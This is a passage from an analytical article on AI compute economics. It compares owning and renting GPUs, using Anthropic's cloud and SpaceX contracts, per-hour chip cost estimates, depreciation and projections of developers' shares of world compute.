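SpaceX made the opposite choice. It agreed to rent Anthropic its entire first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, more than half of what SpaceX owned in Memphis at the end of 2025. The price is up to $15 billion a year, or at most $50,000 per H100e. That is about three times what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, though the real multiple is lower because the price also covers the chips in the second data centre. Anthropic's models compete with SpaceX's own frontier model, Grok, but SpaceX evidently found the rent worth more than the use of its chips. SpaceX is expanding Colossus 2 to about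 1.4 million H100e, so it has given up a much smaller share of its future capacity than of its 2025 capacity.

### How much is left for everyone else

The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. A rough calculation shows how much of this capacity an ordinary outside customer could buy.

| Step | Million H100e left |
|---|---|
| Owned by the five companies | 14 |
| Running, if installation takes one quarter | 11.2 |
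| Without Meta's fleet (1.8) | 9.4 |
| Without the half of Google's fleet that Cloud doesn't get (2) | 7.4 |
| Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity (2.7) | 4.7 |
| Without Microsoft's and Amazon's own use (0.9, assuming a fifth of their fleets) | 3.8 |
| Without Gemini sold through Google Cloud (0.5, assumed) | 3.3 |
| Without OpenAI's and Anthropic's models sold on other companies' platforms (0.7) | 2.6 |

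Everyone except OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore buy the output of about 3.8 million H100e, just over a quarter of the five companies' total. About 1.2 million of these were producing tokens from Gemini, Claude or OpenAI's models. That leaves at most 2.6 million H100e, or 19%, for customers who want to rent chips and choose what runs on them, and many of those chips were already under long contracts. The last row uses Epoch AI's rough estimate that counting services such as Foundry and Bedrock would raise each developer's total compute, including training and research, by about 25%.

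Different assumptions could easily move the result by a million in either direction. If Microsoft and Amazon kept 40% of their running chips instead of 20%, the last row would fall to about 1.7 million. The calculation also assumes that the five companies supplied all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity, although some came from CoreWeave and others, and it leaves out the neocloud capacity that Microsoft rents and resells. Both choices make the result too low.

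The gap between owned and available chips also varies a lot by company. Meta owned 2.3 million H100e of AI compute, compared with about 1 million for Oracle, but outside developers could rent almost none of Meta's. Oracle has no frontier model of its own and rents out nearly all its AI chips, though perhaps half of those it bought in 2025 went to OpenAI. A developer looking for chips might therefore have had a better chance at Oracle than at Meta.

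## Do companies that own chips do better than companies that rent them?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI owned almost no AI chips but was probably using more of them for frontier AI than anyone else. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five frontier developers had for research, training and inference at that time. The table's last column shows how much each company owned, including chips at Google and Meta that were not yet installed.

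| Developer | Million H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Million H100e owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | about 5 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.3 (all of Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.55 |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division that builds Meta's frontier models, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

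The evidence behind these estimates is uneven. The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid because the company disclosed its power capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on a rival's guess, from an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI at 1.9. Reported spending suggests a wider gap, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. If its compute had been in the same proportion, Anthropic would have had about 0.7 million H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval. Its spending may have risen steeply towards December, which would explain some of this difference. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are the widest, and DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

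### Rankings and revenue

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone, was therefore third at best. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, though that score doesn't cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

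Revenue is harder to compare. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Google Cloud brought in $30.7 billion, but that includes revenue from ordinary servers, databases and the rent that Anthropic pays. Most of Meta's $64.6 billion came from advertising, though AI chips help to earn that money too. Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising, as Epoch AI notes, so a company can benefit greatly from its chips without having a leading model.

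Owners also profit when renters succeed. Anthropic, the top-ranked developer, uses computing that other companies mostly own. It spent 58 cents of every dollar of third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, up from 48 cents the quarter before, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### What five cases can show

The two best-ranked developers own almost no chips, so a company evidently doesn't need to own them to build a leading model. Owning many chips isn't enough either, since Meta owned more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic used and its model ranks well below theirs. Meta's case is weaker evidence than its total compute suggests, however, because its frontier lab had only about 1 million H100e and probably had a smaller share of Meta's chips until late 2025.

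Five cases are too few to show how much compute itself matters. Among the four developers other than SpaceXAI, the order by compute used is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, and the order by model ranking is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta. The two orders partly agree (a rank correlation of 0.4), but this could easily be chance, because nine of the 24 possible orders would agree at least as well. The intervals in the table also overlap enough that the actual order by compute could be different.

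The compute estimates are also eleven months older than the ranking, and Anthropic rented much more compute in between. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, before it signed large new compute contracts in April and May. Revenue from popular models paid for chips, so a link between chips and success wouldn't prove that the chips led to the success.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also not typical renters, because both have raised enormous sums, partly from the cloud companies that supply them. A developer that rented chips, ran short of them and fell behind would not be among Epoch AI's five.

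OpenAI thinks compute matters. In April 2026 it told investors that it had a compute advantage over Anthropic, and cited a suggestion by the technology analyst Ben Thompson that Anthropic had offered its model Mythos only through a few partner companies because it was short of capacity (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was making a case to investors, and seven months later Anthropic had the top-ranked model. But OpenAI could still be right about its advantage, because the ranking measures how good a model's answers are, while a shortage of chips mainly limits how many people can get them.

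### What an hour on an owned chip costs

The case for owning starts with price. A chip's owner has to recover the purchase price, plus interest, over the chip's working life. If the equipment costs *P*, the interest rate is *r* and the chip lasts *n* years, the yearly payment is

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ).

At 10% interest over six years, this comes to 23% of the purchase price a year. Six years is an assumption, but it is reasonable while Oracle can still find customers for GPUs more than four years old.

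The example uses $30,000 for an H100 and $40,000 for a Blackwell, both in line with Epoch AI's price estimates, and adds 50% for the server and network. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a Blackwell rated at 1.2 kilowatts needs 2.4. For the building, the industry benchmark is about $10.8 million per megawatt, based on Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, which gives a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt at SpaceX's newer data centre, about a quarter of the benchmark. The example also assumes that the building lasts 20 years, electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and staff, repairs and insurance cost 5% of the equipment's price each year.

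| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, server and network | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| Share of the building | $15,100 | $25,900 |
| Yearly payment on the equipment | $10,330 | $13,780 |
| Yearly payment on the building | $1,780 | $3,040 |
| Electricity per year | $980 | $1,680 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance per year | $2,250 | $3,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$15,340** | **$21,500** |
| Per hour, busy or idle | $1.75 | $2.45 |
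| Per busy hour, at 90% utilisation | $1.95 | $2.73 |
| Per busy hour and H100e | $1.95 | $1.09 |

Equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost, so its working life affects the total far more than the price of electricity does. If the Blackwell were worthless after three years, an hour of use would cost about $4.04. Doubling the electricity price would add only 21 cents.

OpenAI seems to have paid about $16,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, or $1.83 an hour. That is close to the cost of owning an H100, but nearly twice the cost of getting the same computing power from Blackwells, which made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of the year.

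In June 2026, Anthropic paid SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which works out at $5.27 per GPU-hour. If the roughly 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 cost as much as H100s and the other 105,000 were Blackwells, owning all of them would cost about $5.6 billion a year, compared with $15 billion in rent. Together they would have provided about 560,000 H100e, at a rent of roughly $27,000 per H100e per year, about 1.7 times the rate OpenAI paid in 2025.

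The calculation somewhat understates the cost of owning. It uses chip prices from before memory became expensive, and it leaves out the interest an owner pays while a data centre is under construction. But correcting for both would not close a gap of more than $9 billion a year. Even if the equipment lasted only three years, owning would cost about $8.4 billion.

Utilisation doesn't affect this comparison, because Anthropic pays SpaceX's monthly fee whether the chips are busy or idle. Utilisation does matter to a company that could rent by the hour instead. For example, if an H100 costs $3 an hour on demand, owning one is cheaper only if it is busy at least 58% of the time.

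### Other reasons to own

Cloud companies that need more capacity also have to choose between owning and renting. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that a cloud company's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it gets capacity from neoclouds than when it leases data centres for the long term, Millward reports. That is about $35 less operating profit on every $100 of sales. Jassy was explaining why Amazon's approach is better than its competitors', so the figure may be too high. It also compares neoclouds with long leases rather than with ownership, though Jassy treats the two as much the same, and most of Amazon's own capacity is "either owned or long-leased". Amazon owns its Trainium chips, which Jassy says makes them cheaper to run.

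An owner also has more control over when it gets chips, because a renter may have to wait for its supplier to raise money. Anthropic warns investors that some of its suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that if they can't get it they may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with the neocloud Lambda will lapse if Lambda can't secure a lease on its site. Another supplier, Nscale, only has to make its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs.

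Renting chips from a rival also gives that rival information about the renter's business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can see how much computing Anthropic orders and when, and Anthropic told investors that these suppliers might "gain insight" into its business and use it to compete, according to Forlini. For example, if a customer doubles its order for inference chips, the supplier can tell before the public does that a product is selling well.

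An owner can also design chips for its own models, as Google does, while a renter has to adapt to whatever chips its suppliers have. Anthropic says the software that distributes its work over four kinds of chips took years to build. It still benefits from custom chips, since it rents both Amazon's Trainiums and Google's TPUs. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in May that Anthropic's SpaceX contract weakened the case that custom chips would soon displace Nvidia's. But Anthropic has committed, partly in agreements from April, to spend at least $231 billion with Google and Amazon, nearly twice the most it could pay SpaceX. Some of that money may go toward Nvidia chips.

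### Why pay rent at all?

Anthropic announced the SpaceX contract on 6 May 2026 and was using the first chips within weeks, but the 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity it ordered from Google and Broadcom in April won't start to arrive until 2027. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Much of that increase would have gone to other companies if customers had had to wait for a new data centre, and some might never have come back.

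Renting also requires far less cash upfront. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). At the prices in the example, that would buy about 8,000 Blackwells with their servers, or less than 2% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

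A renter can also choose among suppliers. If Amazon's next chip is disappointing, Anthropic can place its next order with Google, while Amazon has to find a use for the chips it has built. OpenAI has gone from one supplier to at least five (Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon), though Microsoft had to give up its exclusivity first. Renting evidently didn't slow OpenAI down, since its compute grew about 17-fold in two years and grew faster than the world's total in 2025.

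The contract determines how much risk a renter avoids. A company that can leave after three months risks little, but SpaceX charges a lot for such terms. Committing to pay for ten years gets a company a lower price, but it then takes on most of an owner's risk without the right to sell the chips if demand falls.

### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's prospectus, amended on 2 November 2026, describes both kinds of contract. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

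| Supplier | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Same |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Same |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | After a fixed period, either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| CoreWeave | reportedly $6.8 billion | Several years |

Anthropic owes these minimum payments only as the cloud companies deliver the computing capacity. If a data centre never opens, Anthropic won't have to pay for it but also won't have the chips it planned to use.

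The largest part of the Amazon contract dates from April 2026, when Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, according to the investment firm InterCapital, which could cover nearly a quarter of that spending.

The SpaceX contract has changed the most since Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms in May. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December. Anthropic also has more security, because neither side can now give notice before the end of January 2027 under one of the two agreements, or before the end of March 2027 under the other. The original terms let either side give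 notice after three months.

These chips were expensive enough to affect Anthropic's results. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Either alone was large enough to explain the loss. If the short-term computing had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

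If Anthropic had owned equivalent chips at the costs in the example, it would have paid about $1.9 billion instead of $5.0 billion and earned an operating profit of roughly $2.5 billion for the quarter. But it could not have bought and installed them in time. Its total compute spending rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The additional computing seems to have been worth having even at SpaceX's prices, although it left little of the added revenue for other expenses.

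Anthropic's commitments now total about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total is higher than the $567 billion in October's prospectus, apparently because it includes leases that haven't begun and contracts signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks it down by date. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, about as much as its annual revenue would be at the third quarter's rate. It has committed $447.5 billion through 2030, and most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Contracts without fixed amounts could add another $150–175 billion.

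Anthropic's payments due from October 2027 through the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. If compute still took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, the company would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, roughly three times its current rate. Anthropic grew twelvefold in the past year, so it could plausibly reach that level, but growth is slowing, and price cuts and discounts already reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. It may also be able to avoid some of these payments, because $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes with a right to terminate.

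OpenAI's position is similar, though it has disclosed less. Its contracts with Oracle and Microsoft and its first contract with Amazon total about $588 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would take nearly 12 years to spend the $588 billion.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX built its Memphis data centres to train and run its own model, Grok, and now earns a large part of its revenue by renting them out. In the third quarter, one unnamed customer provided about $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its $14.6 billion in revenue. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. The amount matches Anthropic's spending on short-term computing in the same quarter, so Anthropic probably bought nearly all of that computing from SpaceX. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public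 company to its AI business.

Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029, about $30 billion in all, to help Google Cloud meet demand. *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX didn't deliver the chips by the end of September, after a month's grace period. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the startup Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029. At full rates, the three customers would pay SpaceX about $50 billion a year.

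At the chip prices in the example, SpaceX's 325,000 GPUs and their buildings would have cost $18–22 billion. Anthropic's original rent would repay that in 14 to 18 months, before electricity and other running costs. This is much faster than Jassy's estimate of just under three years for Amazon's servers and networking equipment, which doesn't include buildings. Morningstar calculates that SpaceX could recover the cost of its AI infrastructure in less than a month, but that is too low because the cost behind it, $2.7 million per megawatt, evidently leaves out the chips. At that rate, the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 needs would cost about $3,800, an eighth of the price of the chip alone.

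Owning chips gave SpaceX a fallback. Its models have attracted far less attention than Anthropic's, but it could rent its chips to Anthropic at a high price. A company that rents its chips has this option only if its contract allows subletting. The fallback works only while chips are scarce.

SpaceX also wanted the short notice period. Musk wrote in May that it was "our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX later told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models if Anthropic left.

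### Moving towards ownership

Anthropic wants to replace its short-term computing with Anthropic Direct, the data centres that partners will build and run for it. It is reserving sites and power early and plans to order most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. The chip leases last about five years, but some of the power contracts last 20, so Anthropic will have to pay for power long after the first chip leases end.

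Anthropic also has something close to ownership of some TPUs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that bought TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. This arrangement splits up the usual roles of an owner. Lenders put up most of the money, Broadcom bears most of the risk that Anthropic won't pay, and Anthropic decides what to run, so the separate company's legal ownership hardly affects deployment.

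Arrangements like this have made money less of an obstacle. Epoch AI concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth, because investors will lend against Anthropic's promise of future payments if Broadcom or Google covers part of the risk. But Musk claimed in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. If so, neoclouds such as Lambda may never deliver what they have promised. Musk owns a large part of a company that competes with them to rent out chips, so he would benefit if they failed.

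OpenAI is reportedly also interested in investing in its own compute, according to Epoch AI. Neither company seems likely to own most of its chips soon. Both need to grow faster than they could if they paid for everything themselves, and they can get many of the benefits of ownership by signing longer leases with companies that don't compete with them.

Compute under contract explains better than compute owned which companies can serve customers and build good models. It correctly places OpenAI and Anthropic among the leaders, and it doesn't credit Meta's frontier lab with the chips Meta uses to choose advertisements. But it treats a ten-year contract and a 90-day one as equal. The compute a developer can count on for at least the next year would be an even better measure. By that measure, Anthropic was weaker in the third quarter than its total suggests, because short-term contracts made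 up about half of its compute bill. If short-term chips cost twice as much as the others, they provided about a third of its compute.

Ownership matters most when a contract ends. SpaceX could take back part of the capacity it rents to Anthropic by the end of April 2027 and the rest by the end of June. Many of the planned replacement chips will arrive later, and Anthropic expects to make only 2% of its $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable payments before October 2027. If SpaceX decided next spring that it needed the chips for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to find several hundred thousand GPUs when most are already sold.

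## How long does an advantage in chips last?

The world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. If it triples again, a company that starts the year with a quarter of the stock and buys nothing will have about 8% at the end, even if it keeps all its chips. After a second year of tripling, it will have less than 3%.

What a company owns therefore matters less, over time, than how fast it buys. If a company starts with a share *s* of the world's stock and buys a constant share *f* of all new chips, and the stock grows *g*-fold each year, its share after *t* years is

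*f* + (*s* − *f*) / *g*ᵗ.

Suppose Google starts with 25% of the stock of AI chips and buys 15% of new chips, while the stock triples every year. Its share is 18% after one year and 16% after two. A newcomer that starts with nothing and also buys 15% of new chips has 10% after one year and 13% after two, so most of Google's head start has disappeared.

At that pace, a lead that a company doesn't renew shrinks by half in less than eight months. If the stock only doubled each year, halving the lead would take twelve months, and if it grew by 50% a year, about 20 months. A slowdown in construction would therefore help whoever owned the most chips when it began. (The formula leaves out retired chips, which matters little while most of the world's chips are so new.)

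Keeping the same share of AI chips is also expensive. If the total stock grew from 20 million to 60 million H100 equivalents in a year, Google would have to add 10 million to keep a quarter of it, twice what it owned at the start.

### Chips, memory and sites

Nvidia can't make as many chips as its customers want. In August 2026 it forecast revenue growth of about 70% in its 2028 financial year (roughly calendar year 2027), which it called "a supply-constrained outlook" (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers' forecasts pointed to "growth doubling", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). If that means revenue would double, about 15% of demand would go unmet. Nvidia has since raised its forecast to 75%, which would still leave about 12.5% unmet.

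Memory and packaging are two of the bottlenecks. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and packaging joins the two on a common base. Nvidia reserves both years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Memory alone accounted for $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia's products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter, so $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production at that rate.

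Large customers can order early as well. Amazon Web Services agreed in August to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reports. At the installation rate Amazon reported in October, this would take about eleven months. Google and Amazon can avoid the wait for Nvidia's products by designing their own chips, but they still have to compete with Nvidia for memory and packaging.

Being large doesn't guarantee that a cloud company gets new chips first. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, among the companies already running Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. According to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the hyperscalers took about a month to bring the new systems into production, half the time they needed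 for the previous generation. Nvidia plans another version in 2027 and a new generation in 2028, so a company that gets the latest chip a few months early doesn't keep that lead for long.

A good site lasts longer than the chips in it. Microsoft expects its long-lived assets, mainly data centres, to earn money for "the next 15 years and beyond", long enough for several generations of chips. In the previous section's cost example, an H100 needed 1.4 kilowatts, while a Blackwell needed 2.4 kilowatts and provided 2.5 times the computing. A one-gigawatt site could therefore hold about 710,000 H100e if full of H100s and 1.04 million if full of Blackwells. By replacing the H100s with Blackwells, the owner would get 46% more computing without new power.

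New sites are hardest to supply where data centres already cluster. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the electricity that data centres will need in 2030 with each region's generating capacity. A region may need new transmission lines or extra supply for peak hours once that ratio reaches 0.25. Ireland's ratio is close to 0.5, Oregon's is above 0.25, Virginia's is between 0.2 and 0.3, and Texas's is below 0.1. In Virginia, a newcomer may therefore be unable to get the grid connections that an established company already has, even with equal money.

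These projections are probably too low. They show the annual electricity use of six large companies rising by 121 to 177 terawatt-hours between 2024 and 2030, which is 14 to 20 gigawatts of constant demand. Microsoft alone has recently been adding about a gigawatt of capacity every quarter, a pace that would add 14 gigawatts in three and a half years. Data centres don't always draw their full capacity, but that can't explain such a large difference.

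### Paying for the next round

Herrera reports that four companies expect capital expenditure of more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres. The last column shows free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment.

| Company | Capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion in the year to September |
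| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Company expects it to stay positive in the year to June 2027 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $165 billion or more (calculated) | Company burned through more cash in the third quarter |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative in the latest quarter |

Alphabet's figure is the $700 billion total minus the other three companies' figures. It is plausible because Alphabet spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter alone, according to D'Innocenzio.

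Amazon shows the financial strain most clearly. Its operations generated $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, 29% more than the year before (Amazon, 2026). Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion to about $211 billion, so it spent $1.25 for every dollar of that cash, whereas a year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍. If purchases rose another 40% and operating cash flow another 29%, the shortfall would widen to about $78 billion.

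Amazon can borrow that much, and Jassy says it can afford the plan. Still, spending can't grow faster than income forever. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year, and puts total AI investment in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, or 3% of US GDP. It says rapid growth isn't guaranteed to continue after 2026.

The world's stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending on chips didn't. Suppose the world adds 30 million H100e in 2026 and ends the year with 50 million, which is roughly the trend. If spending stays flat in 2027 but each dollar buys 30% more computing power, the world adds 39 million, and the stock grows by 78% instead of tripling. A company that started 2027 with a quarter of the stock and bought nothing would end the year with 14%, rather than the 8% it would have if the stock tripled.

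### Do chips stay useful for six years?

Amazon reported its highest operating margin ever in the same quarter as the negative cash flow. Both can be true because of depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so a Blackwell that costs $60,000 with its server and network reduces profit by $10,000 a year. If Microsoft assumed a life of three years, the same chip would reduce profit by $20,000 a year.

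Investors disagree about whether six years is a realistic useful life for the chips. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler pointed out that the contracts in the company's backlog lasted only 2.5 years on average. If the chips are worth little once those contracts end, Microsoft's profits look too high today.

Hood replied that the average includes many short contracts for Office and other software. For some of the largest customers, Microsoft has sold its GPUs "for the entire useful life of the GPU". Anthropic's six-and-a-half-year contract fits this description. Nadella added that Microsoft buys some hardware every year, so the whole fleet never ages at once, and uses software to run even the latest models on older chips.

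Hood's answer is a good one about Microsoft's own risk, because a customer that has signed for six years bears the loss if the chip is obsolete after four. But it doesn't show that the chip will still be useful in its sixth year, and the contract protects Microsoft only while the customer can pay. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the time.

The cost example from the previous section can give a rough idea of a chip's economic life. Owning an H100 cost $15,340 a year, including $3,230 for electricity, staff, repairs and insurance. Suppose the H100's rent starts at $15,340 a year and then falls as newer chips become 30% more cost-effective each year.

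| Year | Rent | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,340 | $12,110 |
| 2 | $11,800 | $8,570 |
| 3 | $9,080 | $5,850 |
| 4 | $6,980 | $3,750 |
| 5 | $5,370 | $2,140 |
| 6 | $4,130 | $900 |
| 7 | $3,180 | −$50 |

The owner would switch the chip off after six years, the lifespan Microsoft uses in its accounts. But the owner would earn 80% of the money in the first three years, when the accounts record only half of the chip's cost. It would recover only about three quarters of the $45,000 it paid, so it would need a higher rent at the start or a long contract at a fixed price. If the site had no power to spare, the owner might have to remove the chip sooner. After the fifth year, the chip would not be worth keeping if the owner counted the $1,780 a year for its share of the building.

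Actual prices have been much more favorable to owners. Oracle's old GPUs now rent for more than they used to, and Amazon says that short-term capacity on its previous generation of Trainium now costs more than it did in the first half of 2026. Both companies profit from the belief that old chips hold their value, and both prices result from a severe shortage, so these prices are weak evidence of what a chip bought today will earn in 2031.

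A shorter useful life for chips would reduce reported profits but not eliminate them. In the December 2025 quarter, about two thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If the same share applies to the $170 billion for 2026, this equipment costs about $113 billion. Depreciation would be about $19 billion a year over six years, or $28 billion a year over four. The extra $9 billion a year is modest for a company that earned $36.6 billion in its latest quarter, although each later year's purchases would add to it.

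### The other buyers

Many of Nvidia's newest chips go to companies other than the hyperscalers. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, and the filing summarised by secwatch.observer splits that revenue by type of buyer.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | All other buyers | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (calculated) | $35 billion | $16 billion | 31% |
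| July 2026 | $49 billion | $40 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The other buyers include neoclouds, industrial companies and government-backed data centres. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that they would make up "roughly half" of its data-centre business (Fortune, 2026).

The hyperscalers' share has fallen less than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the chips they design themselves. Suppose Nvidia supplied 65% of the world's new compute in the autumn of 2026, TPUs 25% and other chips 10%. If the five companies got 56% of the Nvidia chips, 85% of the TPUs and all of the other chips, they got about 68% of the new compute. Their share of the stock would then fall only slowly from the 71% they held at the end of 2025. These proportions are guesses, and Nvidia may define hyperscalers slightly differently. Microsoft and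 Meta also rent from neoclouds, so hyperscalers use some of the chips that others buy.

Neoclouds also need Nvidia's help to keep buying. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* describes credit support of up to $105 billion for one OpenAI campus in Ohio. In August, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that Nvidia had given customers an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owned $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips.

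In November Kress said that Nvidia would be "disciplined" and "selective" in this support. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, argues that this would make Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. The argument makes sense, but the slight fall in the other buyers' share from July to October is weak evidence for it, because sales to those buyers still grew 18% that quarter and Kress spoke after the quarter ended.

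Google and Amazon are giving up part of their lead by selling chips. Google already sells TPUs, and Amazon plans to sell Trainiums outside its cloud at the end of 2027. Jassy says this is because customers keep asking for them. If TPUs are 25% of new compute and Google sells 15% of them, it keeps about 21% of new compute, plus whatever it buys from Nvidia.

Selling its chips to customers can still make sense for Google. If it has more chips than its powered buildings can hold, it can sell the surplus to a customer with a building ready without reducing its own services. Larger orders also spread the cost of designing the chip and give Google more bargaining power with memory suppliers. But if Google could have installed the chips itself, it earns a profit now by giving up computing power that the buyer will have for years.

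### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

A few customers could come to use most of the chips even if the owners kept their share. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach about 80% within five years.

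| Year | World's compute (start = 1) | The two developers' share | Share of that year's new compute they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20% | |
| 1 | 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 81 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 243 | 84% | 95% |

Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and the result in the last column is implausible. In the fifth year, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 95% of all new compute, leaving 5% for Google's own models, Meta's advertising, every company in China and everyone else.

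The world's compute can't triple every year for five years either. It would grow from the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 to 3.9 billion. Even if chips delivered a third more computing per watt each year, as OpenAI's did, that much compute would need about 1,000 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. This limit alone doesn't refute the projection, because the two developers' share would rise just as fast if both growth rates slowed in proportion.

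Their growth relative to the world total is more doubtful. OpenAI's forecast for 2027, if it means 12 gigawatts, implies that its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. With a third more computing per watt each year, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only 11% faster than a world total that triples. At that pace, a 20% share would become 34% after five years. If the two developers had instead started with 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's estimate, and grown at the original rates, they would have 63% after five years rather than 84%.

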